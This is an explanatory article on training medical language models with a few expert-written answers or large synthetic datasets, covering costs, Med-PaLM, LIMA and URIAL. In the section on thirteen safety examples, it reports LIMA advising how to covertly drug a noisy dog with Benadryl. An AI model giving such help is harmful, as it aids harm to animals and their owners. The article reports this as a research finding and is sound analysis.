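# Expert-written example answers or large datasets: training language models for medicine and other safety-critical fields

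## What is the choice between expert answers and large datasets?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one small piece at a time, choosing each piece according to how likely it is to follow what came before. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known products of this kind, and many people now ask them medical, legal and financial questions. To get safe answers, a developer trains the model further on exemplars, which are questions paired with answers that show how the model should respond. The developer can hire doctors, lawyers and other professionals to write these answers, slowly and at a high hourly rate, or can assemble a far larger set from cheaper material, such as exam questions, patient records and, increasingly, text written by another language model.

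The choice between expert answers and large datasets, usually described as quality versus quantity, involves several separate decisions. These are easier to see once the reader knows where in training a written answer has its effect.

### How written answers change a model

Training starts by producing a base model, a language model that can only predict text. Using a vast collection of books, websites and research papers, developers adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it gives a high probability to the token (a word or part of a word) that actually comes next. A base model learns a great deal of medicine this way because the collection contains so much medical writing. But it is not yet an assistant, and after the line "What are the symptoms of appendicitis?" it may produce a sound list of symptoms, four multiple-choice options, or another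 question, since each of these follows such a line somewhere on the web.

Supervised fine-tuning narrows the range. The developer takes a question $x$ and a written answer with tokens $y_1, y_2, \ldots, y_T$, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the answer's next token, given the question and the part of the answer before it. Each token adds a penalty, which is zero if the model was certain of that token and grows as the probability falls. Suppose a patient asks whether to stop taking blood pressure tablets after a month of feeling well, and the doctor's answer begins with "No". If the model gives "No" a probability of 0.2, that token adds 1.61 to the loss, using natural logarithms. Once training has raised the probability to 0.9, it adds 0.11. The developer repeats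 this for every token of every answer in the dataset.

Nothing in the formula stands for truth or safety. Nazar (2025), in *How to Design, Create, and Evaluate an Instruction-Tuning Dataset*, lists "Yes, you can stop your medication if you feel fine" as an example of a harmful training answer, and fine-tuning on it would raise the probability of "Yes" by exactly the same mechanism. Everything in an exemplar is a target for imitation: the facts, but also the length, the warnings, the degree of confidence and whether the answer includes a question about the patient's other medicines. (Terms vary in this literature. Nazar, an allergy specialist in Gdańsk, calls this stage instruction fine-tuning and keeps "supervised fine-tuning" for continued training on medical text.)

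Later stages of training do not require an example answer to copy. To make preference data, a person or another model reads two answers to the same question and marks the better one. The developer commonly trains a separate model to predict these labels. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The grader may be the model trained on preference labels, an automatic test, or a model that applies a rubric, which is a weighted list of criteria for a good answer. Because a score does not show the model a better answer, reinforcement learning mostly selects among answers the model already writes some of the time, whereas an example answer can contain something the model would hardly ever have produced.

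OpenAI's InstructGPT was an early example of these stages. Released in 2022, it combined human-written answers with human rankings. Nazar recounts that people preferred the output of a version with 1.3 billion weights to that of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. This method has since become standard, and laboratories now buy a lot of expert time for reinforcement learning. In *This doctor is training AI to do her job*, a CNN report from early 2026, Gold describes the work of Alice Chiao, who used to teach emergency medicine at Stanford. Chiao asks questions from her own practice, as a patient or a doctor would ask them, and steps in when an answer is misleading, alarmist or unsafe. Experts like her grade the answers against a rubric agreed with colleagues, and further training steers the model towards answers that earn good grades.

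Experts still write answers for this process, but some of the uses of those answers have changed. *Medical Expert (M.D./D.O.)*, a 2026 recruitment page from Mercor, a San Francisco company that supplies experts to AI laboratories, invites physicians to write up a case with its laboratory results and imaging, along with the reference answer used to grade a model. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, follows a contractor on another Mercor project, where several hundred people wrote sample questions, an ideal answer to each, and then a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. The same paragraph by a doctor can therefore serve as text for a model to imitate, a standard for grading, or a first draft from which to develop grading criteria.

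### Who wrote the answers, how many there are, and how varied the questions are

A developer can change any one of these without changing the others. For example, a cardiologist can write a thousand answers about one heart rhythm disorder, while a model can write the same number about a thousand different conditions. Expert authorship is also not the same as quality, since a tired specialist can write a poor answer, and Chiao told Gold that the models she trains sometimes give answers she would not have thought of.

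Nazar sorts medical datasets by how people made them. Fully manual sets, in which experts prepare everything, include MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA. Cautious developers want expert-written data, but these sets consist largely of exam or research questions with a short correct answer. A letter or a "yes" gives a model very little explanation or caution to imitate. Manual sets of long, ideal answers are much rarer and more expensive.

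Software and a language model generated all 400,000 question-answer pairs in MIMIC-Instr from a public database of hospital records. The total overstates the variety, because about 350,000 of the pairs come from a little over 100 templates, which GPT-3.5 then paraphrased. That is roughly 3,000 pairs per template. These pairs train a model to extract facts such as diagnoses and treatments from a record. The other 50,000 draw on discharge summaries and require clinical reasoning about matters such as likely complications or follow-up. The template pairs outnumber them seven to one, but that ratio doesn't measure their relative importance.

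For MedInstruct-52k, experts curated 167 seed examples, and GPT-4 expanded them into more than 52,000 instructions. Clinicians set the range of subjects, and models supplied nearly everything else. AlpaCare, a 2023 model trained on this set, beat earlier medical models by up to 38.1% in tests of free-form answers, even though some of those models had learned from larger datasets. AlpaCare's training data differed from its rivals' in authorship, number and variety all at once, so the comparison can't show which difference caused the improvement or establish that quality matters more than quantity. The models compared are also several generations old. Nazar adds that the best proportion of human seeds to generated examples remains unknown.

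### What makes a field safety-critical

For training data, a field is safety-critical when errors can cause serious harm, users cannot easily check the answer, and rare cases matter. Medicine meets all three criteria, and so does much of law and personal finance. For example, a client who misses a filing deadline because of bad legal advice may lose the claim, and will probably discover the mistake too late.

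Answers in these fields are harder to check than in programming, where language models improved fastest. The article in 凤凰网 explains that a computer can test automatically whether code compiles and prints the right output, so a model can improve by trial and error without an expert. Very few other kinds of professional work provide such a clear signal. The people asking the questions are also often the least able to spot an error. Nazar points out that patients with little medical background may miss false content that a clinician would catch. An error in the training data can therefore spread widely before anyone notices it.

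Dataset size also affects whether rare cases are included. Suppose that one question in 10,000 involves a particular dangerous condition. A dataset of 50,000 questions, drawn at random from what people ask, would contain about five examples of it. A random set of 65 would have less than a 1% chance of containing any. An expert who writes only 65 answers can include the condition on purpose, but must then leave something else out. Nazar notes that data on rare diseases and underserved populations are scarce. Synthetic cases can fill some of the gap, though they may also carry over biases from the data used to create them.

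These features of the field favor different approaches. A developer has reason to choose the writers of exemplars very carefully if users cannot check the answers, but also to want many exemplars, and especially varied ones, if the danger lies in unusual cases. Because money and doctors are limited, the developer may have to choose between the two.

### What the answers cost

A rough estimate of the cost of expert answers needs a time per answer and a rate of pay. In *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), clinicians who answered hard multiple-choice exam questions and criticised a model's answers reported a median of 29 minutes per question. At that speed, 65 answers take about 31 hours, 1,000 take 483 hours, and 50,000 take about 24,000 hours, or twelve years of full-time work for one doctor. Writing an ideal answer from scratch may well take longer. The Information's *Mercor’s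 Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* describes at least 300 people who earned $100 an hour answering expert-level questions for use by OpenAI, at about two hours a question. At that speed, all the totals above would be about four times as high.

Doctors' pay for this work falls within a fairly narrow range, though some listings offer more. Bloomberg Law's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) reported that doctors, bankers, lawyers and engineers were in some cases earning hundreds of dollars an hour. Mercor's *Medical Expert*, a 2025 listing for physicians, offered $130 to $150 an hour, plus a $30 hourly bonus for top performers. Mercor's 2026 page for physicians lists $115 to $150, and its *Radiologist* lists $125 to $140 for work that includes writing reference solutions. Moneywise's *‘The train has left the station’* (2026) cites a Mercor listing for physicians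 at up to $250 an hour, and JL (2026), in *The Newest Gig Economy*, reposts a Wall Street Journal article by Katherine Bindley that gives the same figure for a dermatologist.

The price of a model-written answer depends on the model and the answer's length. The table below assumes 2,000 tokens per answer at $20 per million output tokens, or four cents per answer. These are round numbers for illustration, and real prices vary widely.

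| Answers | Doctor's hours, at 29 minutes each | Pay at $115 an hour | Pay at $250 an hour | Model-written, at 4 cents each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 31 | $3,600 | $7,900 | $2.60 |
| 1,000 | 483 | $56,000 | $121,000 | $40 |
| 50,000 | 24,167 | $2.8 million | $6.0 million | $2,000 |

On these figures, a doctor's answer costs between $56 and $121, roughly 1,400 to 3,000 times as much as a model's. Even if the assumed price of the model were wrong by a factor of ten, the doctor's answer would still cost over 100 times as much. A budget of $100,000 buys between 830 and 1,800 answers from doctors, or 2.5 million from a model. Other professions are no cheaper. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports, citing Bloomberg, that recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys up to $400 an hour, which would make a 29-minute answer cost $193. Angelo's *Chief people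 officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills’* (2026) found Mercor offering finance experts up to $150 an hour.

The table is unfair to the doctors in one respect, because it compares answers that a professional has thought about with answers that nobody has read. Nazar insists that people must check fully synthetic medical data for errors and potential harm. If a doctor spent five minutes on each of 50,000 model-written answers, the review would take about 4,200 hours and cost between $480,000 and $1.0 million, hundreds of times the cost of generating them. Most of the saving from synthetic data therefore depends on how much of it the developer is willing to leave unread. Expert-written answers need review too, and Nazar recommends that two people assess every example independently. The figures in the table leave out the cost of this review and whatever the recruiting company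 adds to the doctor's pay.

How much the cost of expert answers matters depends on who is paying. Gold cites a PitchBook estimate that the market for this kind of expert training work is worth $17 billion or more. According to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), Mercor alone was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day by August 2026, up from the roughly $2 million Angelo reported in January. At that rate, $6.0 million for 50,000 doctors' answers equals about a day and a half of Mercor's payments to contractors. A large laboratory can afford that, but a university group or a hospital building its own model generally cannot, and may be limited to a few hundred expert answers.

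Specialists can also be in short supply even when there is money to pay them. Mozibox's *What Doctors Are Earning to Train Medical AI*, based on reports from physicians, mentions several who spent 10 to 20 hours a week on this work on top of full-time clinical jobs. At 15 hours a week, 100 such doctors would need about four months to write 50,000 answers at 29 minutes each. That is feasible for a common specialty but not for a disease with a few dozen experts worldwide, and a model's other training data are scarcest for such diseases.

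Nazar says a model usually needs at least a few thousand or tens of thousands of example answers to show a visible gain, though the optimal number is unknown. Paying doctors to write even 3,000 answers would cost $167,000 to $363,000. Outside the richest laboratories, the case for having experts write everything therefore depends on models needing far fewer answers than Nazar's minimum.

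## What did a few dozen clinician-written answers change in a medical model?

In December 2022, *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi and colleagues, 2022) described Med-PaLM, a Google medical model that had learned from only 40 clinician-written answers, roughly a hundredth of Nazar's minimum. The revised version, published in *Nature* the following July as *Large language models encode clinical knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi and colleagues, 2023), gives the number as 65. The ratings are almost identical, so both versions probably describe the same model, with the count corrected in the second.

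The team started from Flan-PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model that Google had fine-tuned to follow instructions on many general tasks. It correctly answered 67.6% of the questions in MedQA, a set modelled on the US medical licensing exam, which was over 17 percentage points better than any earlier model. But clinicians who read its answers to ordinary health questions judged that only 61.9% agreed with scientific consensus. Including example answers in the prompt did not solve this problem, so the team trained the model further.

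### How 65 answers became a prefix

The team drew the example questions at random from three collections of questions from the public. HealthSearchQA contains common web searches, such as "Is blood in phlegm serious?" LiveQA contains questions that people sent to the US National Library of Medicine, and MedicationQA contains questions about drugs. Five clinicians in the US and UK, with experience in primary care, surgery, internal medicine and paediatrics, wrote the answers. They discarded questions for which they could not give an ideal answer.

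Adjusting all 540 billion weights would have taken a great deal of computation, and clinicians' time was scarce, so the team used a form of prompt tuning. A language model first converts each token of its input into a list of numbers called an embedding, which in Flan-PaLM has 18,432 numbers. Prompt tuning adds artificial tokens whose embeddings can take any values, so it isn't limited to the embeddings of real tokens, as a written prompt is. Training then searches for values that make good answers more likely.

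The team called its version instruction prompt tuning. It went as follows:

1. The team froze the model, so that none of its own weights could change.
2. They created 100 artificial tokens and filled them with random numbers between −0.5 and 0.5. This prefix had 100 × 18,432 numbers, or about 1.84 million.
3. They put the prefix in front of an ordinary written prompt, which contained instructions, sometimes a few worked examples, and then the question.
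4. They computed the loss on the clinician's answer, as in supervised fine-tuning, but adjusted only the prefix to reduce it.
5. They repeated this for 200 steps, with 32 examples in each step.

In ordinary prompt tuning, developers train a prefix for one task and use it instead of a written prompt. The Google team used one prefix for all three collections and kept a separate written prompt for each.

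The prefix has about one trainable number for every 293,000 in the frozen model. Training ran for 200 steps of 32 examples each, or 6,400 examples in all, so with 65 exemplars it would have used each one about 98 times.

A clinician also helped choose the final model. The team trained prefixes with several settings, and the clinician ranked the resulting answers to questions held back from training. Singhal and colleagues preferred this to an automatic score because the probability a model gives to a reference answer may be a poor guide to how people judge the answers it writes. Expert selection as well as expert writing therefore contributed to Med-PaLM, and the published results do not separate their effects.

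### What the raters found

The team took 140 new questions from the same three collections, 100 of them from HealthSearchQA. Flan-PaLM, Med-PaLM and a panel of clinicians each answered every question. Nine other clinicians, based in the US, UK and India, then rated the answers, one clinician per answer, without knowing who or what had written them. Five people in India with no medical background separately judged how helpful the answers were.

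| Share of answers that... | Flan-PaLM | Med-PaLM | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| agreed with scientific consensus | 61.9% | 92.6% | 92.9% |
| could lead to harm | 29.7% | 5.9% | 5.7% |
| could lead to severe harm or death | 11.0% | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| left out important information | 47.6% | 15.3% | 11.1% |
| contained incorrect or inappropriate content | 16.1% | 18.7% | 1.4% |
| contained such content of great clinical significance | 8.3% | 10.7% | none |
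| were wrong or inapplicable for some group of patients | 7.9% | 0.8% | 1.4% |
| were helpful, according to lay raters | 60.6% | 80.3% | 91.1% |

Most of these changes are far too large to be due to chance in which questions the team sampled. The fall in potentially harmful answers, from 29.7% to 5.9%, is more than five times its standard error. The raters scored Med-PaLM about the same as the clinicians on agreement with consensus and on harm, but lay readers still clearly preferred the clinicians' answers.

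Incorrect content is the exception. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the tuning taught Med-PaLM to write in more detail, and that a longer answer leaves out less but has more room for mistakes. One of their examples fits this. A physician who was asked whether stress causes nosebleeds wrote two sentences about blood pressure. Med-PaLM gave the same explanation, added burst blood vessels and changes in clotting, repeated the point about clotting, and advised anyone with frequent nosebleeds to see a doctor.

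The explanation is plausible but only partly tested. *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Singhal, Tu and colleagues, 2023), a later paper on a successor model, reports that the median answer to the same 140 questions was 566 characters long for Med-PaLM and 338 for the physicians. It gives no length for Flan-PaLM, which is needed to test the explanation. The written prompt may also have encouraged long answers, since it asked for "useful, complete, and scientifically-grounded" ones.

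It is also uncertain whether errors increased. The rise from 16.1% to 18.7% is three or four answers out of 140, and the margin of error on the difference is about nine percentage points either way. It is safer to conclude that the exemplars failed to reduce this kind of error. On a related measure, Med-PaLM did better than Flan-PaLM, with 16.9% of its answers showing signs of incorrectly recalled knowledge against 23.1%. The gap between Med-PaLM and the clinicians is much more certain, as Med-PaLM's answers were about 13 times as likely as theirs to contain something they should not.

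Raters found incorrect or inappropriate content "of great clinical significance" in 10.7% of Med-PaLM's answers, yet thought that only 5.9% could lead to any harm. They must therefore have considered some clinically important faults harmless. Singhal and colleagues call the harm ratings subjective estimates, partly because nobody had specified who would be using the answers or for what. The near-tie on harm therefore does not show that the model had become as accurate as a doctor.

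The method did not improve exam results either. In a preliminary experiment, Singhal and colleagues trained another prefix on exam questions, again with examples written by five clinicians. The resulting model scored 67.2% on MedQA, compared with 67.6% without the prefix.

### Did it matter that clinicians wrote the answers?

The Med-PaLM experiment, often cited as evidence that expert data works, shows that training a model on a small set of clinicians' answers with a suitable method can greatly improve other clinicians' ratings of it. It can't show that the writers had to be clinicians, because it compared the model only with a version that lacked this extra training, not with one trained on the same number of answers by other people.

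A proper test would have trained several prefixes in the same way, on the same questions, and changed only who wrote the answers. Besides the clinicians' set, there might have been one from medical students, one from careful writers with access to a good reference site, and one from a language model. If every set had reduced potentially harmful answers to around 6%, the improvement would be due to the format, such as full paragraphs with advice on when to see a doctor, whereas if only the clinicians' set had done so, it would be due to their expertise.

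LiveQA and MedicationQA already included reference answers that could have been used for a rough version of this test. Singhal and colleagues note that the reference answers in existing datasets often came from automated tools or from non-clinicians such as librarians. The team set these answers aside because their sources were inconsistent and nobody had written them as models of a good long answer. Those are sensible reasons not to grade against them, but training a prefix on 65 of them would have taken little compute and given some idea of what the clinicians added.

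The experiment also used only one number of exemplars, so it can't show whether 20 would have done as well or whether 500 would have removed the remaining errors. The untuned model had some expert influence too, since clinicians had helped choose the worked examples used in written prompts. There was no comparison group to test the careful selection of exemplars, which the paper describes as very important.

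The ratings add further uncertainty because only one clinician rated each answer, so a low score may reflect a poor answer or a strict rater. Nine raters shared 420 answers, about 47 each if they divided the work evenly, so one unusually lenient person could affect around a ninth of the results. Differences as large as the one between Flan-PaLM and Med-PaLM are probably too big for this to explain, but small differences are less reliable. When Singhal and colleagues reanalysed the ratings, the 95% intervals for the share of potentially harmful answers were 2.1% to 10.0% for Med-PaLM and 2.9% to 11.4% for physicians. The true rates could be equal, or one could be a few times the other.

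For the successor model, three physicians rated each answer to the 140 questions, which made it possible to measure inter-rater reliability. Singhal and colleagues report values above 0.8, which they call very good, on ten of the twelve rating questions, and above 0.6 on the other two. They used Randolph's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{A - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

where $A$ is the proportion of cases in which two raters agree and $k$ is the number of possible ratings. This measure assumes that raters who guess would choose every rating equally often. Suppose instead that two raters each label a random 5% of answers harmful, without reading them. They will agree 90.5% of the time, mostly on answers that neither has labelled, and with two possible ratings their kappa will be 0.81. High values are therefore easy to get when nearly all answers are good, and they do not establish that the physicians picked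 out the same bad ones.

The choice of questions matters at least as much. The exemplars and test questions came from the same three collections, so Med-PaLM was tested on the kind of question its exemplars covered. Singhal and colleagues later wrote 240 questions designed to draw out harmful or biased answers, on subjects including suicide, drug use, medical misinformation and unequal access to care. Physicians found no potential for harm in 61.9% of Med-PaLM's answers to these questions, compared with about 94% for the ordinary ones. Flan-PaLM was not tested on the new questions, so the exemplars may still have helped. But Med-PaLM's near-tie with clinicians on everyday questions was a poor guide to how it would handle difficult ones.

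### Med-PaLM 2 combined expert answers with exam questions

Google announced the successor, Med-PaLM 2, in March 2023. It started from a newer and stronger model, PaLM 2, and this time the team fine-tuned the model itself instead of learning a prefix. Singhal and colleagues also added a large quantity of exam questions to the training data:

| Training data | Examples | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
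| MedQA (US exam questions) | 10,178 | 37.5% |
| MedMCQA (Indian exam questions) | 182,822 | 37.5% |
| HealthSearchQA (long answers) | 45 | 17.6% |
| LiveQA (long answers) | 10 | 3.9% |
| MedicationQA (long answers) | 9 | 3.5% |

The 64 long answers, almost exactly the number used for the first Med-PaLM, made up 0.03% of the examples but received 25% of the sampling weight. Each therefore appeared in training about 1,000 times as often as the average exam question. The team chose these proportions by experiment, looking for a single model that did well on every kind of question. They combined a big, cheap set of questions that had short, checkable answers with a tiny, expensive set of prose answers, so they didn't have to choose between quantity and quality.

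Combining the two lowered exam performance only slightly. The mixed model scored 85.4% on MedQA, while a version trained only on MedQA scored 86.5%, which was briefly a record. Special medical training was soon no longer necessary for a high exam score. The base version of GPT-4, a general-purpose model, scored 86.1% with five examples in its prompt, and *Multimodal Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* reports that GPT-4 has since passed 90%.

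On the original 140 questions, physicians did not rate Med-PaLM 2's answers significantly differently from answers written by physicians. Most answers from both earned the top rating, so the ratings could show little difference between them. Singhal and colleagues therefore ran a second test with 1,066 questions, in which a physician compared two answers side by side and chose between them on nine criteria. The table shows six of these.

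| Which answer... | Med-PaLM 2 | Physician | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| better reflects consensus? | 72.9% | 11.8% | 15.3% |
| shows better recall of knowledge? | 80.1% | 8.8% | 11.2% |
| shows better reasoning? | 73.0% | 8.4% | 18.6% |
| omits more important information? | 6.3% | 64.0% | 29.7% |
| is more likely to cause harm? | 6.7% | 44.5% | 48.8% |
| has more inaccurate or irrelevant content? | 26.6% | 14.1% | 59.4% |

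Med-PaLM 2 did better on eight of the nine criteria. The exception was inaccurate or irrelevant content, which had also been the first Med-PaLM's weak point.

Physicians judged the human answer the likelier of the two to cause harm in 44.5% of pairs, but when they rated answers one at a time, they found no potential for harm in about 93% of those written by doctors. A short, sound answer can lose a side-by-side comparison because the longer one also mentions a warning sign. On the 140 questions, Med-PaLM 2's median answer had 794 characters and the physicians' had 338, and Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that length may have helped the model. The doctors had unlimited time and could look things up, but they were writing for a layperson of average reading ability, with no particular patient in mind and no examples of what the raters would consider a good answer. Some of the model's advantage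 may come from thoroughness that a doctor would have supplied if asked.

Med-PaLM 2's results also suggest that a stronger model can write longer answers without making more errors. Its answers were 40% longer than Med-PaLM's, yet physicians found inaccurate or irrelevant information in 10% of them, compared with about 19% for Med-PaLM. The difference falls just short of statistical significance, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if longer answers simply contained more errors.

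The cause of the improvement from one model to the next is unclear, because the base model, the training method and the exam data all changed together. The set of long expert answers barely changed, if at all, so more expert writing cannot be the explanation.

### Fifty-three letters that made a model worse

A small set of expert writing does not always help. When an American health insurer refuses to pay for a treatment, the patient's doctor can appeal by letter. Kiser, Waters and colleagues (*Large language models to help appeal denied radiotherapy services*, 2024) tested whether language models could draft these appeals. They collected 53 real letters by radiation oncologists at one academic institution, and an oncologist wrote a matching prompt for each. They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, on the pairs, expecting its letters to improve.

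The test used 20 invented cases similar to those in the training letters, ten with a bare outline and ten with a full clinical history. The fine-tuned model wrote a letter for each case, as did the ordinary GPT-3.5, GPT-4, and GPT-4 with internet search. Three radiation oncologists scored all 80 letters without knowing which model had written each one.

| Median score | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 after fine-tuning | GPT-4 |
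|---|---|---|---|
| Language (out of 3) | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Use of the patient's details (out of 4) | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Clinical reasoning (out of 3) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Readiness to send (out of 4) | 3 | 1 | 3 |

The fine-tuned model received the lowest possible median score, 1, on every measure. For readiness, that score meant that revising the letter would take longer than writing a new one. The model's letters were about twice as long as the others, with a median of 1,183 words, and they tended to become incoherent as they went on. One ran to 2,537 words and ended in gibberish about perjury and a federal court. In another, for a man with prostate cancer, the model made up his age, the date of his diagnosis and his other illnesses. The model had still learned some of the phrasing and structure of the real letters.

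Kiser and colleagues conclude that the task was too complex to learn from so few examples, and suspect that the number required would be impractically high. OpenAI advised at the time that 50 examples could be enough for an improvement, though the right number varied greatly. Sample size probably doesn't fully explain the result, since Med-PaLM had learned from about as many. The letters were proofread before they went to the insurer and again before training, so the model is unlikely to have picked up the gibberish from them. A fault in the training process seems more likely. Google's team compared several settings and asked a clinician to pick the best result, whereas Kiser and colleagues report on a single fine-tuned model. Their training set was also narrow, with 45 of the 53 letters arguing for proton therapy.

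The two starting models also differed. Flan-PaLM wrote poor answers to health questions, so almost any sensible example might have helped. GPT-3.5 could already write a good appeal, so fine-tuning could improve its letters only a little but could make them much worse. In 98% of their ratings, the oncologists said GPT-3.5's ordinary letters would have saved a doctor time.

*Fine-tuning a local LLaMA-3 large language model for automated privacy-preserving physician letter*, a 2025 study from the same specialty, fits this pattern. It used LLaMA models, which a hospital can run on its own computers. Without fine-tuning, the models could not write adequate physician letters. After training on the hospital's own material, a version of LLaMA-3 with 8 billion weights produced letters in the hospital's style, including diagnoses, treatment histories and recommendations. Physicians who reviewed ten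 cases gave the letters an average of 3.4 out of 4 for clinical benefit, although the model still had trouble going beyond the information it was given.

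## Why can so few examples change a model's behaviour?

The 65 answers used to train Med-PaLM were too few to teach it much medicine, yet clinicians rated its answers far more highly than those of the untuned model. A common explanation is that the model already had the knowledge and the examples only taught it how to answer. The standard version of this idea is the superficial alignment hypothesis, named in *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023). It proposes that a model gains nearly all of its knowledge and capabilities during pretraining, the stage that produces the base model, and that alignment, the later training that turns the base model into an assistant, teaches it which of the many kinds of text it can already write to use when responding to users.

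If the hypothesis is true, a small set of examples should be enough to make a model a good assistant. Zhou and colleagues tested this with 1,000 examples.

### What LIMA learned from 1,000 examples

| Source of the examples | Number | Average answer, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 523 |
| Stack Exchange, other subjects | 200 | 530 |
| wikiHow | 200 | 1,811 |
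| Reddit's r/WritingPrompts | 150 | 274 |
| Written by the researchers | 200 | 334 |
| Super-Natural Instructions, an existing training set | 50 | 92 |

Three quarters of LIMA's examples came from websites, and much of the quality control was filtering. The team took highly rated answers of between 1,200 and 4,096 characters from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums, and dropped any in the first person. The researchers wrote 200 answers themselves, in the even tone of a helpful assistant, and commissioned none from outside experts. LIMA is therefore evidence for careful selection and a consistent style, but provides little evidence about professional expertise.

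The team fine-tuned LLaMA, a base model with 65 billion weights, for 15 epochs, or passes through the whole set. They then read sample answers and picked a version from between the fifth and tenth. They also fine-tuned the same base model on the 52,000 examples of Alpaca, which another language model had written. Crowd workers compared answers to 300 new prompts and preferred LIMA's to the Alpaca-trained model's more often than the reverse. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as the answer from DaVinci003, an earlier OpenAI model, in 65%.

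These models are all obsolete, but the comparison with Alpaca is still useful because both models had the same base model, which means the data must have made the difference. The two datasets differed in authorship and selection as well as size, so the team also ran ablations, experiments that try to change one ingredient at a time. These used a version of LLaMA with 7 billion weights, and ChatGPT graded how helpful the answers were from 1 to 6.

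A model trained on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange answers scored half a point higher than one trained on 2,000 unfiltered ones. It also scored significantly higher than a model trained on 2,000 wikiHow articles, which are well written but all answer "how to" questions. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference from wikiHow to the greater variety of the Stack Exchange questions, but acknowledge that the two sites may differ in other ways. Increasing the number of filtered Stack Exchange answers up to 16-fold did not visibly change the score.

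The grading scale makes that last result weaker than it looks. The top grade requires headings, bullet points or numbered lists, and none of the six grade descriptions includes whether the answer is correct. Sixteen times as much data could have made the model more accurate without raising its score.

Still smaller additions also had large effects. LIMA's training set had no conversations with follow-up questions. Adding 30 such conversations raised the share of excellent replies in ten test conversations from 45.2% to 76.1% and reduced failures from 15 in 42 replies to 1 in 46. Adding six examples with complicated layouts made the model much better at following a requested structure, including for a marketing plan, a type of document that did not appear in the training data.

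### A simple model of the mechanism

A base model has learned from the writing of careful doctors, careless forum users, advertisers, novelists and many others. Suppose that it is simply a mixture of these kinds of answerer. If kind $k$ has share $w_k$ and would give answer $y$ to question $x$ with probability $p_k(y \mid x)$, then the whole model gives it with probability

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_k w_k \, p_k(y \mid x)$$

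Suppose also that training does nothing except change the shares, according to Bayes' rule. Each exemplar then multiplies the odds in favour of careful answerers by the ratio of its probability under them to its probability under everyone else. If careful answerers start with a share of 1% and each exemplar is three times likelier under them, the odds after $n$ exemplars are

$$\frac{w_{\text{careful}}}{1 - w_{\text{careful}}} = \frac{0.01}{0.99} \times 3^n$$

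The careful share rises to about 21% after three exemplars, 71% after five and 99.8% after ten. A likelihood ratio of three per exemplar is modest for a long answer. A 300-token answer reaches it if each token is, on average, only about 0.4% likelier under a careful answerer. A paragraph of expert prose contains plenty of evidence about what kind of person wrote it, so a handful of exemplars can be enough to change the model's behaviour.

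The same model predicts that exemplars can't teach a language model facts it lacks. A weighted average can't exceed its largest component, so if every kind of answerer gives the right dose of a new drug with a probability of at most one in 1,000, changing their shares can't raise the language model's probability above that. On this model, exemplars can bring out only the manner and knowledge of the doctors in the training text.

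Real training differs from this picture in several ways. Gradient descent, which adjusts a model's weights in small steps to reduce the loss, can change the answerers themselves as well as their shares, so a model can learn new facts. It also uses each example repeatedly, whereas Bayes' rule counts each piece of evidence once. As LIMA's training continued, its answers improved while it became worse at predicting Stack Exchange answers it had not seen. If training had changed only the shares, those answers should have become easier to predict, so it must also have fitted the model to the particular wording of its 1,000 examples.

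The examples are also not independent evidence. After a model has seen one careful answer about blood pressure, a second, very similar answer has a likelihood ratio closer to one than to three. An example on a new subject can rule out the possibility that the answerer is careful only about blood pressure. This may be why LIMA improved with more varied questions but not with more answers from the same source.

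### Thirteen safety examples

LIMA's training set included 13 prompts that were toxic or malicious to some degree, with answers that refused all or part of the request and explained why. The team then tested the model on 30 sensitive prompts. It replied safely to 24, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. It refused to provide a celebrity's address. But when a user wanted something that would "look natural" to slip into a noisy dog's food, it suggested the antihistamine Benadryl and gave instructions for using it.

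Zhou and colleagues found that LIMA was more likely to reply unsafely when a request's malice was only implied. The mixture model suggests a reason. If two answerers both refuse openly malicious requests, but only one notices hidden motives, each is equally likely to have written a refusal of an openly malicious request. Such refusals therefore leave the odds between the two unchanged, however many are added. Only examples that the two would answer differently can change the odds, and someone has to think of them.

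Taken literally, the mixture model also greatly underestimates rare failures. In it, the share of careless answerers falls to one in 600 after ten exemplars and one in 35 million after 20, yet LIMA was trained on 1,000 and still failed on a fifth of the sensitive prompts. A real model's manner varies with the question, so exemplars about cookery or calculus may have little effect on its behaviour when someone asks about an overdose.

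An average score can easily hide this. Suppose one in 1,000 questions to a medical service comes from a suicidal person who hides their purpose behind an ordinary question about tablets, and the model answers 40% of these dangerously. Out of a million answers, 400 would be dangerous, but the other 99.96% could be safe. Thirty test prompts would be very unlikely to reveal the problem unless someone had chosen them to test for it. Even if LIMA had passed all 30, its true failure rate on such prompts could have been almost 10%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 prompts without a failure, so a developer who can train on a small dataset still needs a large one for testing.

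### How much was already in the base model?

If exemplars only select a behaviour the base model already has, a good prompt should do the same without training. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) tested this with URIAL, a fixed prompt of about 1,000 tokens that contains general instructions and three worked examples. Other language models graded the answers from 1 to 5. The base model Mistral-7B averaged 4.63 with this prompt, and its developer's fine-tuned version averaged 4.44.

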